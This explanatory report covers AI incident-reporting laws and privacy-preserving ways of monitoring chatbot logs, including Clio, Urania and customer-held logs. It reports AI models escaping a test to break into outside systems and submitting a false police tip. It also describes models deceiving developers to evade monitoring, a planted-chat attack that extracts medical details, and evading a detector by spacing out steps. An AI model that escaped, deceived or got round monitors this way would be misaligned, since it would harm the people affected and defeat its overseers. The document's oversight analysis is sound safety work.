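
Some duties begin with a single event. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires companies that train the largest AI models to report every "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. The law recognises four kinds:

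- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's internal parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons help, unsupervised crime or a model escaping control
- a company loses control of a model and somebody dies or is hurt
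- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies these definitions but sets a shorter deadline.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding that one occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
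| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Public-sector summary, anonymised and aggregated | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both states' incident report forms ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of the model. A PATE student can't provide any of this information. But neither form asks for a user's name or chats, so a company can often report an incident while revealing little about anyone.

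The harder problem is discovering the incident. If the safety team works only with a student and nobody else at the company reads the logs, the company may truthfully have nothing to report. California's reporting period starts at discovery, so it never starts if the company never looks. New York's "reasonable belief" is a broader trigger, but a differentially private release can hardly create such a belief about a single user, since at ε = 1 it can multiply the odds by at most 2.7. A promise not to read users' logs could therefore also let the company avoid reporting, whether or not anybody intended it.

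The yearly summaries look more like the output of PATE, but officials write them after reading each report. They also don't need to be differentially private. A state that received two reports in a year would learn almost nothing from that count after noise of typical size one was added to it.

Many troubling events fall outside both laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on putting the law into practice, lists getting enough information about serious incidents among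 California's remaining tasks.

Smaller events can matter just as much to the people involved. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Anthropic model that was making up tasks for itself on randomly chosen webpages submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia on July 18. The tip fits none of the four kinds of incident, but detectives can deal with it if they know which one it is. A statistic about how often models misbehave on websites doesn't help them identify it.

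### Leaving single cases to the data holder

The simplest reply is that the overseer doesn't need the individual cases. The company's own authorised reviewers could open the logs of a user in danger, act on what they find and send the overseer only noisy totals. This would keep sensitive chats inside the company and let someone respond in time.

This kind of oversight also leaves the company as the only judge of its own decisions. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province says the company should have told the authorities about the shooter's chats. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI had already flagged them. If that is true, the detector worked and the failure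 came later, in a decision about one person. A regulator who saw only totals could learn that a company had flagged, say, 4,000 users for violence and told the police about 12, but not whether it should have reported another.

A report that exists only because of one user's chats also conflicts with the privacy promise, since no finite ε with a tiny δ can cover it. The company would have to tell users in advance that the guarantee has an exception and what triggers it.

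### Hardware, proofs and weaker privacy for outliers

Secure hardware could let the regulator run its own program on the hospital's raw records without either side's staff seeing the other's secrets. If the hardware confirms which program ran on which data, the hospital can no longer secretly leave out patients whose records would embarrass it. But the hardware doesn't change the detection limit, which still applies if the program's output is differentially private. A program that reports that a certain patient is in the records reveals that fact, however well the hardware shielded the computation.

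Cryptographic proofs have a similar role. Before the first query, the hospital could publish a fingerprint of its dataset, a short code that would change if anyone altered a record. If a court later ordered the hospital to disclose ten charts, the court could check that they were the ones used to train the teachers. That would make a disputed label partly traceable. It wouldn't help with the hospice error, because the fingerprint doesn't show whether a record was correct in the first place.

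Some researchers have tried to relax the guarantee itself. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (2017) protects only the records that a policy marks as sensitive, and it also hides which records those are. For the chatbot company, ordinary chats would be the sensitive ones and chats showing serious harm would lose their protection. The company can't simply publish all the harmful chats, because anyone known to use the chatbot but missing from the list would then be exposed as an ordinary user. It has to withhold some harmful chats at random. An ordinary chat never appears, and a harmful one fails to appear with probability 1 − p, so the definition requires

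$$1 \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}(1 - p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \;\le\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 1 the company can release each harmful chat with a probability of 63%, so with twenty such chats the overseer would almost certainly see several of the actual chats. This is much better than full differential privacy, under which a test that never raised a false alarm could detect a single record with a probability of at most δ.

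The weak point is the policy that sorts the chats. It has to identify a harmful chat from the chat alone, so chats involving a new kind of harm would stay protected like ordinary ones. If the policy also wrongly marked one user in 1,000 as harmful, a company with a million users would expose about 630 innocent people to show the overseer about 13 of the twenty real cases.

*DPOAD* (2022) looks for unusual records rather than harmful ones. The data owners first release noisy versions of their data. An analyst estimates how anomalous the records look and sends back the distribution. The owners then use it to adjust the noise so that anomalies get less privacy while normal records keep theirs. The paper reports much better accuracy on abnormal data. This makes sense for data such as readings from faulty sensors. Among patients, however, the unusual records belong to people with rare diseases,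 who are the easiest to identify and may have the most to lose. The method could also miss a competent fraudster, whose chats may look normal.

### Opening some records under conditions

The remaining option is to let someone outside the company open some raw records. SB 53 has a modest version of the rules this would need, requiring the emergency office to restrict access to companies' confidential risk summaries to staff "with a specific need to know". For chat logs or medical charts, the rules could also require a written reason for each record, approval by a second person, a cap on the number of records, and a permanent log that both the data holder and the regulator can inspect.

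After its July review, Anthropic discussed much wider access with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, covering all the transcripts and some use of the models. It planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withhold the others to protect the organisations its models had broken into. It is reasonable to give a trusted examiner full access and everyone else very little, but this was easier to offer because the transcripts came from tests, and users' logs would need tighter limits.

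Reviewers would achieve little by opening records at random, so they need some indication of which ones to open. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the twenty medication cases among a million users, they would have to open the logs of about 139,000 people. They would have had to sample about 55,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs to have the same chance of catching at least one of the six.

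The private methods can help show an overseer where to look. A student model can screen for common harms inside the company, and a noisy count well above zero is a good reason to ask for the cases behind it. The first sign of a harm that nobody has thought to count will more likely come from outside the company, from a doctor, a relative or the user. A user who complains can also agree to let the regulator read their chats, which settles the privacy question for that user without any noise. This doesn't work when a patient has died or when a chatbot user is planning to hurt someone else. Those cases need access rules set beforehand, because there may be only a day to decide.

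## Chat logs: how providers and outside researchers study them

No AI company has said publicly that it uses noisy teacher votes to monitor chats for safety. The big providers rely on automated classifiers and on investigators who can look into individual accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and influence campaigns. Some of this work has to end in a report about a particular person, and a release with a low ε can't support such a report. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 of these reports to NCMEC, the US centre for missing and exploited children.

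To study general chatbot use, companies have built tools that label or group chats and release only totals or summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of how such tools can leak, reports that OpenAI's tool sorts chats into predefined categories and publishes only results that combine data from 100 users. Microsoft and Google have comparable tools. The best documented tool is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights.

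### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. A language model reads each chat and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. The answers are called facets.
2. The software turns one facet of each chat into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups chats with similar numbers into clusters.
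3. It drops any cluster with too few chats or too few accounts.
4. A model looks at a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary seems to contain private information.

In a test on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time. An audit of 5,000 real chats found no private information in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 chats cost about $49, so a company can afford to repeat it often.

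Clio is better suited than PATE to finding a new harm, because nobody has to think of the right query first. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. The spam was hard to recognise in any single chat but stood out once Clio grouped similar chats.

Anonymous summaries alone don't show a company which accounts to ban. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the company uses a different version of Clio for safety work, with results that staff can link to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see these results, so users' privacy in this version depends mostly on access restrictions.

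### A minimum size without noise

Clio's minimum cluster size and PATE's consensus threshold both hold back a result until enough people's data supports it, but Clio can require much less support. Annamalai and colleagues set Clio's minimum at 50 chats in their tests. In PATE with 250 teachers, a new harm has to reach about 173 users before half the teachers are likely to have seen at least one example.

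If a chatbot persuaded twenty users to stop their medication, they would be too few to form a cluster of 50. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release, so these users' chats might end up in a broad cluster about medication, under a title that doesn't mention the harm. Sampling further increases the number of cases needed. If a company analyses 250,000 chats out of 25 million, a harm has to occur in about 5,000 chats for 50 of them to be in the sample.

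An exact minimum also gives no formal privacy bound. Suppose the minimum is 50 users, and somebody knows that exactly 49 users other than a particular person asked about a rare disease. If a cluster about the disease appears, that person must have asked too. Their data changes the probability of the cluster appearing from 0 to 1, which no finite ε allows unless δ is 1.

Adding noise to the count fixes this. With Laplace noise at a scale of 1, a cluster of 49 passes the threshold 18% of the time and a cluster of 50 passes half the time. If the cluster appears, the odds that the fiftieth user asked rise by a factor of at most 2.7, the limit set by ε = 1. PATE's threshold has the same kind of bound, though its noise is much larger.

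The noise protects only the decision to release the cluster. A model that then reads the chats and writes a summary can still repeat something private. Tamkin and colleagues say they did not use differential privacy for this reason, since Clio produces rich text and formal guarantees are difficult to apply to it.

### URANIA, a differentially private alternative

*Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, applies a formal privacy guarantee. It still groups chats into clusters, but the model that writes the summaries never receives the chats. The system finds the cluster centres with a differentially private algorithm and assigns each chat to the nearest one. It adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that fall below a threshold. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords in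 each cluster, adds noise to the counts and gives the most common keywords to another model, which writes the summary from them alone.

The total privacy loss is the sum of the losses from the three noisy steps:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{centres}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sizes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{keywords}}$$

If the company draws the keyword list from private chats, the total privacy loss increases. Everything after the noisy steps is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee holds even if a model does not follow its instructions and tries to reveal a name.

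The fixed keyword list is a serious limitation for safety work. If a new scam has no keyword of its own, its cluster might be labeled "money" and "advice". The system can take new keywords from the private chats, but only those that enough chats share.

Liu and colleagues measured how many topics survived by comparing their results with those of a simplified copy of Clio run on the same public chats. The totals in the table include a loss of 1 each for the cluster sizes and the keyword list.

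| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 91% |
| "Very low privacy" | 17 | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting, with ε = 5, gives a weak guarantee. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest, partly because the private algorithm places many cluster centres far from any real chats.

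When a language model compared summaries of the same chat, it preferred the private one 62% to 70% of the time. But both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model rated them separately, so the preference is weak evidence that the private summaries are good. The missing topics are a bigger concern for an overseer, and Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics were missing.

*Urania*'s guarantee applies to each chat separately, and extending the method to cover all of a user's chats is still an open problem. *SHIP* (2026), which compares *Urania* with other differentially private methods, points out that most existing work also counts each attribute separately, so an overseer could learn how many chats were in Japanese and how many were about medication, but not how many were both.

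Google has since used *Urania* on real chats. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. They sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters, such as pictures of people in Brazil jerseys, and dropped clusters of fewer than 50. The privacy guarantee for each conversation was very strong, with a total ε of at most 0.04 and δ = 0. For a user with 100 conversations, ε would still be at most 4.

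Such a low ε is practical here partly because the clusters are big. A single count at ε = 0.04 needs noise with a typical size of 25, or 1% of an average cluster of about 2,500 conversations. Random sampling also lowers ε, as it does in Private-kNN. If a company samples one chat in 1,000 and analyses the sample at ε = 3.7, the guarantee for all its chats is about ε = 0.04, but the sample leaves out about 999 of every 1,000 harmful chats.

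The Gemini study was research on usage, not safety monitoring. For viral images, the researchers kept only clusters that matched trends they already knew from the press and other sources. The study shows that a company can describe common uses of a chatbot under a strong privacy guarantee, but it provides little evidence about finding rare or unexpected uses.

### Three outside studies of Claude

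In 2026, three outside groups used Anthropic Insights to study how people use Claude. They were a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, the evaluator that Anthropic also approached about its security incidents. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May without reading any of them. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

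The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford group found that Claude's warmth correlated with users being more positive, and its refusals correlated with users pushing back. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older ones.

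All these findings rest on Claude's own reading of the chats. The Oxford result is the most vulnerable to bias in that reading, because Claude judged both its own warmth and the user's mood from the same conversation. If Claude tends to read a friendly exchange as friendly on both sides, that tendency would create some of the correlation. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures for Clio cover only the topics of chats, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. METR has better evidence for its measure. It found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers.

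The outside researchers couldn't check doubtful answers against the chats, and they had little chance to revise their questions. Anthropic's staff refine a question many times over several weeks, but the outside researchers could practise only on WildChat, a public collection of chats, because repeated privacy reviews of Claude's chats would have taken too long. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's chats. Anthropic removed the answers to one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had caused errors in the tool's output.

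Questions about harm are especially easy to get wrong. If researchers ask Claude what it did badly in each chat, it will find a fault in every one. The instructions for writing summaries also encourage it to name harmful behaviour clearly, so it may label a cluster of ordinary legal questions "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters to estimate how common a harm is. It suggests first sorting chats into fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable".

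Anthropic paid for the runs and chose the partners. Under the agreements, it could review the results for only four things: users' privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Staff read every cluster description before sharing it and altered or removed a few:

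| Study | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford (without the deleted question) | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described misuse, but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. That is sensible for data that anyone can download, but a safety overseer would want those descriptions more than almost anything else. The samples also excluded all business customers, and the Claude Code sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

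Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave it to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify a user. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy breach, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will also make small groups of harmful chats harder to see.

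The audit is good evidence that a determined stranger can't easily identify people from this release. It doesn't provide a bound like ε, and exact figures can still reveal more than Anthropic intends. The company gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which users' frustration was low in 70% and medium in 29%. Anyone can work out that the user in the one remaining conversation was highly frustrated. Anthropic treats this as a breach only if it exposes an identifiable person or group.

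### Extracting medical details

Anthropic also considered an attacker who plants chats, hoping a summary will reveal something about someone else's. It judged this possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Annamalai and colleagues tested such an attack on a copy of Clio they ran themselves. They mixed invented medical chats with real chats from WildChat and assumed the attacker already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker then planted chats, read the summaries and tried to learn the target's disease.

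The attack extracted the disease from up to 65% of the target chats in a copy of Clio built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models. When the attack gave an answer, it was almost never wrong. An attacker who only guessed from the known facts was right 22% of the time. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the attack gave a confident answer for only 17% of the targets.

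These tests used only 1,000 other chats. With 100,000 other chats and Claude models, the attack succeeded for 2% of the targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. That rate is low, but those people would have no protection. In a test across four model families, the model that checks summaries for private information rejected none of the 163 summaries that had revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them its best privacy score.

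When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access. Annamalai and colleagues replied that filters are unreliable without a formal guarantee, because an attacker can disguise the attack further. They also argued that the research pilot increases the danger, since outside researchers and their acquaintances may know what a study will ask.

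Anthropic's doubts about the attack are reasonable if the attacker is a stranger, because Anthropic announces the dates of a sample only afterwards and most planted chats would never enter the sample. They are less convincing if the attacker is close to a study and may know its questions in advance. The Imperial College audit couldn't settle the question, because the auditors received finished summaries and couldn't plant chats. Nobody has shown that the attack works on Anthropic's live system.

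Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of *Urania*. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attack's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, between 58% and 100% were right. The noise therefore helped in practice, even though both values of ε are far too high for the proof to rule out a leak. One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz of Google, also co-wrote *Urania*, but the comparison is plausible because *Urania*'s summaries can contain only words from a fixed list.

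### Counting five chats

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that the company used Insights to look for election misuse in 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules.

The number of chats behind the 0.002% figure depends on how many of the 250,000 conversations analyzed came from the United States, because the post gives its main percentages as shares of US conversations. If all of them did, 0.002% is five chats, or anywhere from four to six before rounding. If a quarter did, it is about one. The figure can't be a share of the 14,375 political conversations alone, because 0.002% of those is less than one chat.

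Suppose it is five, and the company publishes the count with Laplace noise at a scale of 1/ε:

$$\text{published count} = 5 + \mathrm{Lap}(1/\varepsilon)$$

At ε = 1, the published count is within three of the true count 95% of the time, so a reader would learn that violations were rare and probably not zero. At ε = 0.1, it is within 30 of the true count 95% of the time. The published count would be negative 30% of the time, and a week with no violations would show five or more just as often.

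The overseer could wait a year for more data, but the election would be over by then. If every weekly sample contained the same number of violations, the year's total would be about 260, and a single yearly count at ε = 0.1 would be quite readable.

At ε = 1, sampling adds more error than the noise does. Five violations in a sample of 250,000 chats are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005%. Labelling mistakes could add even more error. If the model wrongly flags one innocent chat in 10,000, it adds 25 false violations to the five real ones. A person could correct this by reading the 30 flagged chats, but the research version of Insights doesn't allow that.

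The count also can't help the company stop the five users, because at ε = 1 it reveals almost nothing about whether any particular person was among them. For that, a safety team would need a classifier that runs on all the traffic and links its results to accounts. The team can use the sample to estimate roughly how much such a classifier should be finding. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share of US conversations about elections or voting rose to more than 5% on Election Day, while misuse "remained rare". A rate measured in a quiet week in October may therefore not have been accurate for November.

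### Logs that the customer keeps

Businesses often want stronger promises than ordinary users get, and many had zero data retention, under which the AI company deletes prompts and answers after processing them. For its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replaced this with 30 days of storage. The company argued that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately and then deleting it would miss the pattern. Banks and other regulated firms said they couldn't use the models on those terms.

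In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. They send any alert to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, so no Anthropic employee has to read the logs.

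OpenAI had previewed a similar system a month earlier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The one exception to the privacy promise is that OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review them, because US law requires it to report them.

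Both systems can catch a single offender, which PATE can't do at a low ε. They add no noise, and an alert may depend entirely on one employee's chats. They protect privacy by limiting who sees the alert, so it matters who can check that they work.

The customer has the logs, so it can check whether an alert was justified, but it can't easily find what the detector missed without a better way to search them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the moving window is. An attacker who spaced the steps of an operation far enough apart might never trigger an alert.

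Anthropic knows how its detector works but may never learn whether the alerts were right unless customers tell it. Unlike OpenAI's, its announcement doesn't mention any signal that returns to the company. If the customer itself is doing something dangerous, the alert goes to the people responsible for it.

A regulator is in the weakest position because it has neither the logs nor the detector. When OpenAI announced its system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders couldn't yet verify the central claim that the software finds patterns across conversations without any employee reading them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes secure hardware that can prove to an outsider how it accesses and processes data. Such proof would be stronger than a written policy, but it would show only that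 the approved detector ran, not that it works well. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties.

A regulator could test the detector by staging misuse on the accounts of a few customers who agree to it, with some of the misuse packed into one day and some spread over two months. The regulator would learn which kinds of misuse don't trigger alerts, and might also learn the length of the detector's window. No one would have to read a real employee's chats.

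Customers could also report how many alerts they confirmed as real misuse, with noise added. If 100 customers each had five confirmed alerts and added Laplace noise at ε = 1, the total would be 500, give or take about 14. The regulator would learn the amount of misuse across the industry without learning much about any one alert. It would still have to trust each customer to investigate its own staff and count honestly. A customer with something to hide could report none.
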